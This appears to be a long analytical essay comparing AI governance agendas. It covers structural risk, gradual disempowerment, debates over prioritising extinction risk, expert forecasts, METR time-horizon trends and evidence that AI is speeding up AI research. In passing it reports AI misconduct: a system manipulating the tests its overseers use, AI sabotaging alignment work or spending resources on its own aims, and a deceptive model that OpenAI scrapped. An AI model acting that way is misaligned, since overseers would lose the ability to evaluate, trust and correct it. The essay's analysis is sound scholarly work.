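Accidents and systemic risks are sometimes hard to tell apart. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading led to 20,000 erroneous trades, and American financial markets suddenly lost about a trillion dollars in value before automatic safeguards stopped the fall. Dafoe lists this as an accident, but it involved many programs reacting to one another, so it fits his definition of systemic risk about as well.

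Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, added a structural perspective to the distinction between misuse and accidents. Misuse is the unethical use of AI, such as faking a voice to trick someone into sending money. In an accident, a system behaves in unintended ways. The structural perspective covers how technology changes the situation in which people make decisions, and how that situation affects the technology. Their historical example is the railway system before the First World War, which worked as intended and which nobody misused. Its interlocking timetables meant that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which on a prominent but disputed view helped to cause the war.

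Zwetsloot and Dafoe identify a structural risk by asking whether the danger would remain much the same if one person or organisation behaved better. They compare such risks to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the snow. In a hypothetical example, if ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk is 40%. Making one of them perfectly safe reduces it only to 37%, while a rule that halves the danger from all ten reduces it to 22%.

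The most useful example in Dafoe (2018) is a fatal crash involving one of Uber's self-driving cars in early 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking about cutting the self-driving unit. If Uber had treated the crash as a failure of perception, it might have spent a lot of money on better vision without fixing the cause.

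The Uber crash does not pass the avalanche test very well, because one manager who insisted on keeping the brake on could have saved the victim's life. It is probably best to treat accident, misuse and structure as three questions to ask about the same event. Someone who instead assigns each event to only one category may conclude that nobody is responsible for a structural harm, or that pressure doesn't matter when there is someone to blame.

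Zwetsloot and Dafoe also wanted a wider range of people to work on AI policy. Those concerned about misuse had looked to experts on other technologies with both civilian and military uses, such as biotechnology, while those concerned about accidents had looked to machine learning engineers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to add social scientists and historians, many of whom study how bad outcomes such as segregation and climate change come about without anyone necessarily intending them.

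### What each framing leaves out

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) say little about rivalry and power. They raise questions about autonomous weapons and mention cyberattacks between states, but they don't discuss what happens when two laboratories compete to finish first. Their agenda therefore offers little help to a developer who knows which precautions to take but is afraid of falling behind by taking them. The gap is understandable in an article for AI researchers, who can do more about a faulty specification than about relations between great powers.

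Bostrom considers competing projects and governments but says little about politics within countries. Elections, courts and soldiers who might refuse an order play almost no part in his priorities. This makes sense if change is sudden, because a system that could take over the world within weeks would leave no time for an election. If change takes decades, such institutions could matter more than anything on his list. One reader of *Superintelligence 29* complained that he had dismissed the idea of a stable ecosystem of competing AIs in a few pages. The complaint is somewhat unfair, since Bostrom's book has a chapter, recommended by Dafoe, on worlds with several powers, but such worlds are not the book's main concern.

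Dafoe deliberately leaves the technical problem to others. In a footnote, he says that all the work needed to build beneficial AI can be divided into AI safety and AI governance, and he summarises only the parts of safety that are especially relevant to governance. This division lets political scientists contribute without learning to train a neural network. But he warns that tests may not be enough, because an intelligent system could work out how its overseers judge it and manipulate the process. An international agency might then certify a dangerous system in good faith. The institutions he hopes for would therefore need technical methods that he does not try to develop.

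### Losing influence gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that making AI systems obey their owners would not prevent the political dangers. They think people could permanently lose their influence over the future without any sudden jump in capabilities, and without AI systems coordinating to seize power. The choice between these framings would matter much less if obedience did prevent those dangers.

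They argue that economies and governments serve human interests as well as they do because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because they need human work. Pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of American output for over a century, and even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its police. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, companies that keep humans in charge will lose out to those that don't. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies will have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, just as governments that live on oil revenues can be less responsive to the public.

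Kulveit and colleagues argue that the parts of society may not keep each other in check, because influence can also spread in harmful directions, as when tobacco companies used their money to shape both laws and culture. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If the government supports everyone who has lost their job to AI, those people depend on it for their income, while it no longer depends on their taxes.

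Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. People who are relatively disempowered may be richer than today but have little say in what the economy produces. People who are absolutely disempowered may be unable to afford land, energy or food because AI systems outcompete them for scarce resources. Either could happen even if the systems did exactly what their users asked. They would then all meet the standard that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) set for a single system, but the result would still be a catastrophe. This outcome resembles Dafoe's fourth danger, the erosion of values through competition.

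*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic's rough notes, replies that the convincing versions of this story depend on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated in the hands of a few people. Suppose wages make up 60% of all income and profits 40%, and AI then takes over all the work. If AI systems own nothing, the 60% goes to the people who own the machines. Even if AI systems could earn and keep wages, a 50% tax would return half of that money to humans, who would then have 70% of all income. Humanity as a whole would therefore not become powerless, though most people might.

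The critic also finds it hard to see how the leaders of the main governments and AI companies would lose control. There may be only a few dozen of them, and if AI is well aligned, they could have truthful advisers to warn them. The critic guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

This is a good reply for the few dozen, but it should reassure everyone else less. A tax on AI helps ordinary people only if those who control the government share the money, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that they would have less reason to do so. A nurse who has lost her job and whose vote no longer counts is in a similar position whether AI systems or fifty billionaires make the decisions. The dispute matters more for choosing a remedy. If a few people would gain from the change, everyone else needs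 laws on ownership and control of the army that can withstand those few, whereas if everyone would lose, even the most powerful people have a reason to help prevent it.

The critic describes a scenario in which everyone loses, and found it more convincing than expected. About twenty leading AI companies compete, customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down long-term dangers, and people slowly come to accept that AI systems may spend resources on their own aims. This scenario requires AI that is somewhat misaligned but does not seek power. The critic suspects this situation would not last, because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment and would probably either solve it or turn out to be sabotaging the work.

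Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this include feedback that increases the danger but none that limits it, such as the opposition that AI would provoke. He also stresses that people act on what they expect. If enough customers expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could cause great social upheaval before such AI exists. He calls this a social singularity.

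Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but expect competition to weaken it. They also describe how people stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which makes employers need the machines even more. But Jedlička is right that a scenario in which opposition always loses is too simple. Strikes and protests might lead to laws that keep people in important jobs, or a frightened government might use AI to suppress the unrest.

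The laboratory in Dafoe's scenario could do little about most of this, because a year of testing its own system would not let it decide how a whole country taxes and uses AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that involves many agents and has no single defining event. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, by controlling how society adopts AI and ensuring people can meet their basic needs.

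### Acting before the danger is visible

All three agendas lean toward working on the problem early. The critic in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* instead suggests leaving most of the work until later, because a gradual danger gives people time to understand it, and they will have powerful AI to help. Bostrom thought work on control had to come before superintelligence. Russell and colleagues compare research on long-term safety to home insurance, which is worth buying even if the house will probably never burn down. Their case is stronger than this comparison suggests, because research might prevent the disaster, which insurance can't do.

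Russell and colleagues and Dafoe also warn against waiting for experts to see the change coming. Russell and colleagues recall that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Dafoe recalls that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, two years before the brothers built their aeroplane. These stories show that even the best-informed people can be badly wrong about timing, but not that any particular technology is close, since other predicted technologies arrived much later than expected or not at all.

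The three agendas are closely connected, so their agreement on this is not surprising. Dafoe cites both earlier texts and thanks Dewey, a co-author of the 2015 agenda, for suggesting the clear statement of the four catastrophic risks in Dafoe's agenda. One of the four is Bostrom's misaligned superhuman system, so Dafoe widens the earlier problem without replacing it.

People would have to respond to gradual disempowerment with strikes, votes, taxes and the refusal to obey orders, and these are the powers they would be losing. Even a slow change can therefore be hard to reverse, which is a better reason to start early than the failures of past forecasts. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring disempowerment by tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions made by AI, and how much popular culture people still create. This would cost little compared with a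 major reform, and would help show whether it was still safe to follow the critic's advice to wait.

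## Was it right to put extreme future risks first?

The three agendas make a strong case for starting early on extreme risks and a weaker one for putting them ahead of everything else. Only Bostrom clearly wanted to put them first. According to *Superintelligence 29*, he ended his book by calling the challenge of AI the most important task of our times. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark asked for only a "modest investment" in long-term research, and Dafoe's preface leaves open whether extreme risks matter most.

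### The authors' own arguments

Russell and colleagues argued that a "non-negligible" probability of very capable AI was enough to justify investing in long-term research, just as a non-negligible risk of fire justifies buying home insurance. They thought few researchers could confidently call the probability negligible, given how badly experts had predicted technology before. Besides Rutherford's remark about nuclear energy, they cited the Astronomer Royal, Richard Woolley, who called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956, a year before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik.

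The comparison with insurance leaves out how much good the research would do. An insurer pays if the house burns down, but safety research may fail. A simple formula takes this into account:

expected lives saved = p × f × N

Here p is the probability of a disaster, f is the fraction of that probability that the research removes, and N is the number of people at risk. Suppose p is 1%, N is 8 billion, and $100 million of research removes a thousandth of the risk. That saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each, which is very cheap. If the research removes only a millionth of the risk, each life costs $1.25 million, and many health programmes would save more people for the same money. The insurance argument therefore works only for someone who also believes the research can reduce the risk enough.

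In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) defends the reasoning behind the argument as a general rule that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. One of his examples is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, after managers overruled engineers who had warned about the effect of cold weather on its seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, but engineers put it at about 1 in 100. For a technology that could kill everyone, Price suggests a very crude upper limit of 1 in 10 million, roughly the chance of a serious accident on a commercial flight.

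This rule seems to let anyone block anything by describing a large enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price accepts that this is a reasonable worry in general, but replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a convincing reason to take the risk seriously. But the probabilities of pandemics and nuclear war aren't tiny either, so the rule can't show that AI should come before them. Price himself recommends working on short-term and long-term AI risks together.

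Dafoe gives three reasons for writing more about risks than about opportunities. Anticipating risks is often more urgent, markets are often less likely to deal with them, and many people dislike losses so much that preventing harm does them a lot of good. None of these reasons favours extreme risks over moderate ones. Markets also neglect air pollution, for example. Dafoe's only stated reason for focusing on extreme risks is that his intended readers already prioritise extreme stakes, which gives nobody else a reason to do the same. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, praised him for stating his focus openly but thought he could have explained it further.

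The threat of a lawsuit discourages companies from causing moderate harms, but Dafoe points out that nobody could pay compensation after human extinction. This comes closer to justifying the decision to put extreme risks first.

### Was the work too early?

Andrew Ng thought that f in the formula was close to zero. In the interview that *Superintelligence 29* reproduces, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Either might be a serious problem hundreds of years from now, but he didn't know how to work on it productively, and he was more worried about AI's effect on jobs.

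Part of Ng's argument doesn't answer Bostrom's. Ng said that most people he talked to did not think AI was on a path to consciousness, but Bostrom's argument only requires a machine that is very good at pursuing the wrong goal, whether or not it is conscious or evil. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni made a similar mistake in 2016, when he used a survey to argue that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Dafoe and Russell replied that Bostrom had never assumed it was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement between Etzioni and Bostrom was about how important and tractable the work was at the time.

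A better reply to Ng concerns timing. One reader in the group found his position somewhat reasonable for technical work, but pointed out that people would easily see overpopulation on Mars coming. They might not notice when work on AI safety became possible, and by the time they did, it might be too late. Dafoe gives the example of penicillin. About ten years passed after Alexander Fleming discovered it before researchers had a compelling demonstration and a major funder recognised that it was worth serious investment.

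The same reader suggested that sceptics could name in advance a test that AI would have to pass before they took the problem seriously. This would have taken little effort. Ng emphasised that good machine translation did not yet exist, and a sceptic who had chosen it as the test would have had to start taking the problem seriously by now.

Ng was partly right that early work would be unproductive. The work on self-modifying systems has had little practical use so far, but research on learning what people want became useful within a few years. He was much further off about the time available. He guessed that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, though he stressed that he didn't know. About a decade later, OpenAI had to scrap a deceptive model.

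### Does concern about extinction crowd out present harms?

Other critics think the focus on extreme risks itself does harm. In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the drive to build AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. They use the acronym TESCREAL for a group of ideologies that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they argue that racism, sexism and other discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. In their view, the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while the movement uses the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

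The history of an idea is useful for asking whose interests a group of researchers may overlook, which is a fair question about a field with such a narrow network of funders. But it can't settle whether the idea is true. If a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone, it would do so whatever the first people to warn about it believed.

The TESCREAL label also covers people who disagree with each other. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative, and *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) warns that sceptics of AGI, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating the people they criticise as more uniform than they are. Torres has compared effective altruism with effective accelerationism, whose supporters want faster AI progress, and finds their visions of the future "more or less identical". But for policy, it matters more that some people under the label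 want to build AGI quickly and others want to stop it.

Gebru and Torres have a stronger argument about testing. Their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, says that engineers can evaluate a system with a specific application, but cannot properly test an "undefined" system such as AGI for safety. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, reports that they would prefer systems with a well-defined scope. Their argument is close to the problem of validity in the 2015 agenda, since nobody can check a system against a specification that doesn't exist. Gebru and Torres share one of the main worries of the safety researchers they criticise but, unlike them, conclude that developers should not try to build such a system at all.

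Attention to extreme risks may or may not come at the expense of people whom AI harms today. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) explains that AI ethics, which deals mostly with present harms such as bias, loses attention only if attention to AI safety grows by more than the total for both fields. Suppose safety gets 20 units of attention and ethics gets 80. If safety rises to 60 and the total stays at 100, ethics falls to 40. But if the publicity raises the total to 160, ethics rises to 100.

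The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the largest test of the claim, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Their three preregistered online experiments included 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. One group read five headlines and short introductions about existential risks. Others read about immediate risks or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

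The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.25 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms. A negative number suggests that the headlines distracted people from those harms. The p-value, adjusted for the number of hypotheses, is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect.

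| Experiment | Question about immediate harms | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024, 3,000 people | Can AI cause them? | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| May 2024, 3,000 people | How likely are they? | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| May 2024, 3,000 people | How significant would they be? | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| June 2024, 4,800 people | Can AI cause them? | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
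| June 2024, 4,800 people | Can AI cause them? | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| June 2024, 4,800 people | How likely are they? | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| June 2024, 4,800 people | How significant would they be? | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven results suggests that attention to existential risks distracts people from immediate harms. It narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger June experiment. People in that experiment also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

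This is good evidence about people's opinions just after they read the news, but weaker evidence about funding. A person can rate every risk 9 out of 10, but a foundation that spends money on one risk has less left for the others. Hoes was fairly cautious in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Questions about jobs received little of the 2015 grant money, but they probably didn't lose funding as a result, because Musk gave his money for AI safety and might otherwise have spent it on something unrelated.

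Häggström, who works mostly on the safety side, describes two earlier studies with similar results. Grunewald found that AI ethics gained attention and resources in 2023 after two widely publicised open letters about AI risk. The release of GPT-4 that spring may explain much of this, since it could have increased interest in both fields. Friedrich found in an experiment that people became more supportive of dealing with AI ethics problems after reading about AI safety concerns.

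Another possible drawback of warnings about extinction is that they persuade few people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Campaigners who care most about extinction might therefore win more support by also talking about present harms, at least where the same law would help with both.

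They could find allies among groups that work on those harms. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but objects to making AGI the sole focus while highly capable models already need urgent governance. This complaint is more moderate than Gebru and Torres's. The evidence on public opinion does not refute it, because legislators have limited time even if their voters can worry about several things at once.

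### Does the case depend on an intelligence explosion?

The philosopher David Thorstad questions the singularity hypothesis, the forecast behind Bostrom's priorities. The hypothesis is that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad argues that it rests on assumptions about growth that lack adequate support. He also argues that the leading defences of the hypothesis, including Bostrom's 2014 book, fail to overcome the case for scepticism.

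One common doubt is that each improvement may be smaller than the last. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) proves that this alone does not rule out a singularity, in the mathematical sense of unlimited growth within a finite time. Suppose that AI improves in steps, and that step n takes a time Tₙ and adds ΔAₙ to its ability. A singularity occurs exactly when the times add up to a finite total and the gains do not:

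Σ Tₙ < ∞ and Σ ΔAₙ = ∞

The gains can shrink as 1/n, for example, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … eventually exceeds any number.

Growth of this kind can still be unimpressive in practice. Suppose that the first step takes a year, each later step takes half as long as the one before, and the nth step gains 1/n as much as the first. Infinitely many steps would then fit into two years. But if no step can take less than about an hour, only 14 steps fit into roughly the same period, and their combined gain is about 3.3 times that of the first step. Another year of hourly steps would raise the total to only about 9.7 times the first step's gain. The theorem gives the conditions that a defender of the singularity hypothesis has to establish, but Thorstad can still ask for evidence that real AI development meets them.

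Extreme risks can also deserve priority without such a strong hypothesis. *Rebooting the Singularity* argues that technology will progress rapidly for a time once AI can contribute to AI research. That could happen without any system becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Some of Dafoe's risks don't even require AI that improves itself. For example, lie detectors and autonomous weapons could keep a dictator in power. Thorstad's criticism therefore weakens Bostrom's case for solving the control problem before anything else more than it weakens Dafoe's agenda.

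Thorstad has also questioned how much good reducing existential risk does. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, its expected survival is 4 centuries (0.8 ÷ 0.2), and removing this century's risk completely would raise that to 5. If the risk is only 1% every century, removing this century's risk raises expected survival from 99 centuries to 100. The gain is one century in both cases, because a higher risk also leaves a shorter future to save.

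The gain is far greater if the danger is temporary. With a risk of 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one, removing this century's risk raises the expected number of centuries from 8,000 to 10,000. Bostrom has some reason to expect a drop like this, since he thinks superintelligence could reduce other risks. But it is an extra assumption, and people who think the present danger is very high need it to claim that reducing the danger is overwhelmingly valuable. Without it, the gain is still a century of human life, which would easily justify a modest investment if the research had a reasonable chance of working.

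In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an Into AI Safety podcast interview recorded in October 2025, Thorstad argued for focusing on poverty, disease and the rise of authoritarianism instead of speculative scenarios about the far future. His priorities partly overlap with Dafoe's, whose first catastrophic risk is robust totalitarianism.

### Should institutions and resilience come first?

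In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept much more of the forecast than Thorstad does. They consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to ask how institutions could make trials faster, perhaps by doing more of the testing in computer simulations.

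*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet and contrasts this view with Bostrom's picture of superintelligence. One reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, says the essay is popular primarily because people would like it to be true. That may explain the essay's popularity, but it isn't evidence that the essay is wrong.

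Kapoor and colleagues want a broad range of defences against AI risks, with alignment as only one of them. They call resilience the most neglected defence and want to make it central. This choice is attractive by Bostrom's own test of robustness. A hospital that can keep treating patients when its computers fail is better prepared for criminals, foreign governments and misaligned AI, and nobody has to know in advance which will attack.

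But resilience has limits. Organisational bottlenecks mainly slow people who need permission. A drug company has to wait for a regulator, but a criminal who uses AI to break into a bank does not, so some harms could spread faster than the benefits. Resilience also depends on being able to recover, which is impossible after extinction. It should therefore come first for disasters that leave people able to respond, while society has to rely mainly on prevention for the others.

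Kapoor and colleagues also consider the more extreme possibility. They want to measure how close AI is to automating AI research, so that people get early warning of the effects. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents had produced. Their emphasis on institutions also puts them fairly close to Dafoe. They disagree more sharply with people who expect superintelligence to overwhelm institutions, and with critics of the AI industry who rely mainly on slowing down capabilities.

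### The line between near-term and long-term risks

By dividing research into short-term and long-term, Russell and colleagues separated questions by how much a reader had to accept about future AI. A reader who doubted that very capable machines would be built could still support the short-term research, which would be useful even if AI improved slowly.

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, described two rival camps: "presentists", who focused on near-term AI, and "futurists", who focused on long-term AI. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, considered the divide a mistake. They argued that people worried about the distant future should care about policies and collaborations on current issues, because these could strongly affect long-term outcomes. They also thought people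 worried about the present could benefit from the other camp's forecasts and contingency plans.

Prunkl and Whittlestone, one of whom worked at FHI, argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how far into the future its effects reach, how certain those effects are, and how extreme. For example, if banks use biased software to refuse loans, the technology is current and the harm fairly certain, but some families could be poorer several generations later. Researchers who think only in terms of two camps may miss such problems. Prunkl and Whittlestone chose to work mostly on the longer-term effects of current and near-future AI, mainly because others had neglected them.

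*Bridging the gap* proposes an "incompletely theorized agreement", a legal idea in which people support the same policy without agreeing on the reasons. One person might want companies to report AI incidents because of biased hiring software, and another because humans could lose control of AI. The 2015 open letter won its broad support in a similar way. Such agreements are less useful when someone has to divide up money, as the Future of Life Institute did soon after the letter, because people's reasons affect which work they want to fund.

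Faster progress in AI has made the labels more confusing. Häggström noted in 2024 that many estimates of the time left before a critical breakthrough had fallen from decades to less than ten years, and proposed abandoning the term "long-term". As of December 2026, when a problem arises is a poor guide to which camp it belongs to. The deceptive model that OpenAI scrapped that year was an immediate problem for the company, but it raised the question, from the long-term half of the 2015 agenda, of whether people can keep control of a very capable system.

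## Which of Dafoe's factual questions can now be answered?

How much priority extreme risks deserve depends partly on facts, and Dafoe listed many that nobody knew in 2018. Since then, researchers have learned a lot about how quickly AI is improving and whether it speeds up AI research. They have learned less about its effect on jobs, and very little about how much it would cost to make advanced AI safe.

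### How soon will AI surpass people at everything?

Dafoe reported that AI experts gave a roughly 10% chance that AI would be better than all humans at all tasks within a decade, and a 25% chance within two decades. The figures came from a 2016 survey of 352 researchers that he carried out with Katja Grace and three colleagues. He warned that the forecasts were not especially reliable, because the respondents were not experts at forecasting and nobody knew whether events they called 10% likely happened about 10% of the time. But he thought more careful methods gave a similar timeline.

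Grace and colleagues repeated their 2016 survey in 2022 and 2023, and published the 2023 results, from 2,778 researchers, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In 2016, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. That date moved to 2060 in the 2022 survey and to 2047 in the 2023 survey, the first after ChatGPT's release.

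The answers also depended heavily on the wording. In the 2023 survey, the 50% date for machines being able to take over every occupation was 2116, 69 years later than the date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close together. The gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

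Forecasts about particular tasks are easier to check. In 2016, the researchers expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026, and chatbots were doing so by 2023. Their forecast was a few years too late, but this error is weak evidence about when AI will surpass people at everything, including plumbing and nursing.

That has not happened, and the decade in Dafoe's forecast runs until 2028. If it still hasn't happened by then, the 10% forecast will look reasonable, but so would a forecast of 1%. Some people who follow the field closely now expect much faster progress than the surveyed researchers did. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post from early 2026, gives a median of three years until AGI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the recent acceleration compounds. Such forecasts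 depend on whether current trends continue, which was Dafoe's next question.

### Do inputs predict progress?

Dafoe hoped that researchers could model AI progress as a function of inputs such as computing power, talent and data. The most striking trend he cited came from Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, who found that the computing power used to train the leading systems was doubling every 3.5 months, or growing nearly elevenfold each year.

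That trend did not last. In 2024, Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI estimated that training compute for the leading models was growing by a factor of four to five each year, doubling every five or six months. Over eight years, growth at the 2018 rate would multiply training compute by about 180 million, compared with about 170,000 at 4.5 times a year.

Another figure in Dafoe's agenda showed that a slowdown was coming. The computing power a dollar could buy was doubling only every three to five years, so most of the growth had to come from higher spending. If the price halved every four years, developers would have had to spend about nine times as much each year as the year before to keep up the 3.5-month doubling. At that rate, the cost of a training run would have risen from $10 million in 2018 to around $600 billion by 2023.

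Progress in what AI can do has become faster, however. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this with a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its staff estimate how long a human expert needs for each task and fit a logistic curve to each model's results. One can write the curve as

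P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the expert needs, h is the model's time horizon, and b determines how sharply success declines as tasks get longer. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

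If b is 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert about 7 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks that take about 16 minutes. A 27-hour horizon therefore does not mean that people can safely leave the model alone for 27 hours of work.

The doubling times of 3.5 months in 2018 and 3.6 months in 2026 are similar only by coincidence, because the 2018 figure is for an input, training compute, and the 2026 figure is for a result, horizons. From 2019 to 2025, horizons doubled about every seven months, somewhat more slowly than training compute. They now double faster than training compute, if compute is still growing at the rate Sevilla and Roldán estimated. A model of progress based on computing power alone would therefore not have predicted the acceleration.

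Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of capability sped up around the time the first reasoning models came out in 2024. These models work through a problem before answering, and developers train them by reinforcement learning on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizeable share of spending on compute. METR's November results showed no such slowdown.

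#### How far can one trust the trend?

The speed of the trend is more certain than the horizons themselves. As of January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anything from 12 to 62 hours. At the current rate, horizons grow by that factor in a little over four months, so the error hardly matters to someone planning several years ahead.

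One possible bias could also affect the doubling time. If more skilled people did METR's harder tasks and finished them faster, those tasks would look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

Forecasters have predicted the trend with some success. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By March she considered this much too conservative, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the models could already do most of the tasks. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, although the tasks are different.

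A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's chart with data from inside AI companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the projected length was 33 times what OpenAI reported for its own work and 41 times what Google reported.

If AI's horizon on real work grew as fast as the one on METR's chart, a 33-fold gap between them would delay AI's effects by about 18 months without making them much smaller. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, and that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October. If this continues, METR's trend is a poor guide to when AI will take over whole research projects, but a few months of data from one company aren't enough to tell whether it will continue.

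### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Dafoe's question of whether each improvement in AI would lead to a larger one was mostly theoretical in 2018. The best direct evidence now comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR's staff internal data on training and unreleased models, and let them interview employees.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

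This does not mean that AI alone doubled the speed of research. If AI accounts for 60% of the increase, progress would have been 1.4 times as fast as before without AI's help, and AI would have raised it from 1.4 to 2, or by about 43%. That would still be a large effect. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

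Outsiders have good reason to be cautious about the figure. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR's staff also thought much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and the acceleration is much harder to see in public models alone. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when the pace doubles from its earlier level and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the full report, thinks the company has already crossed it. Anthropic has said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

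#### Can AI do research alone?

AI does much worse when it has to carry out a research project alone. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new training technique and compared their work with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Each model had to come up with ideas, run experiments and interpret the results, with 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

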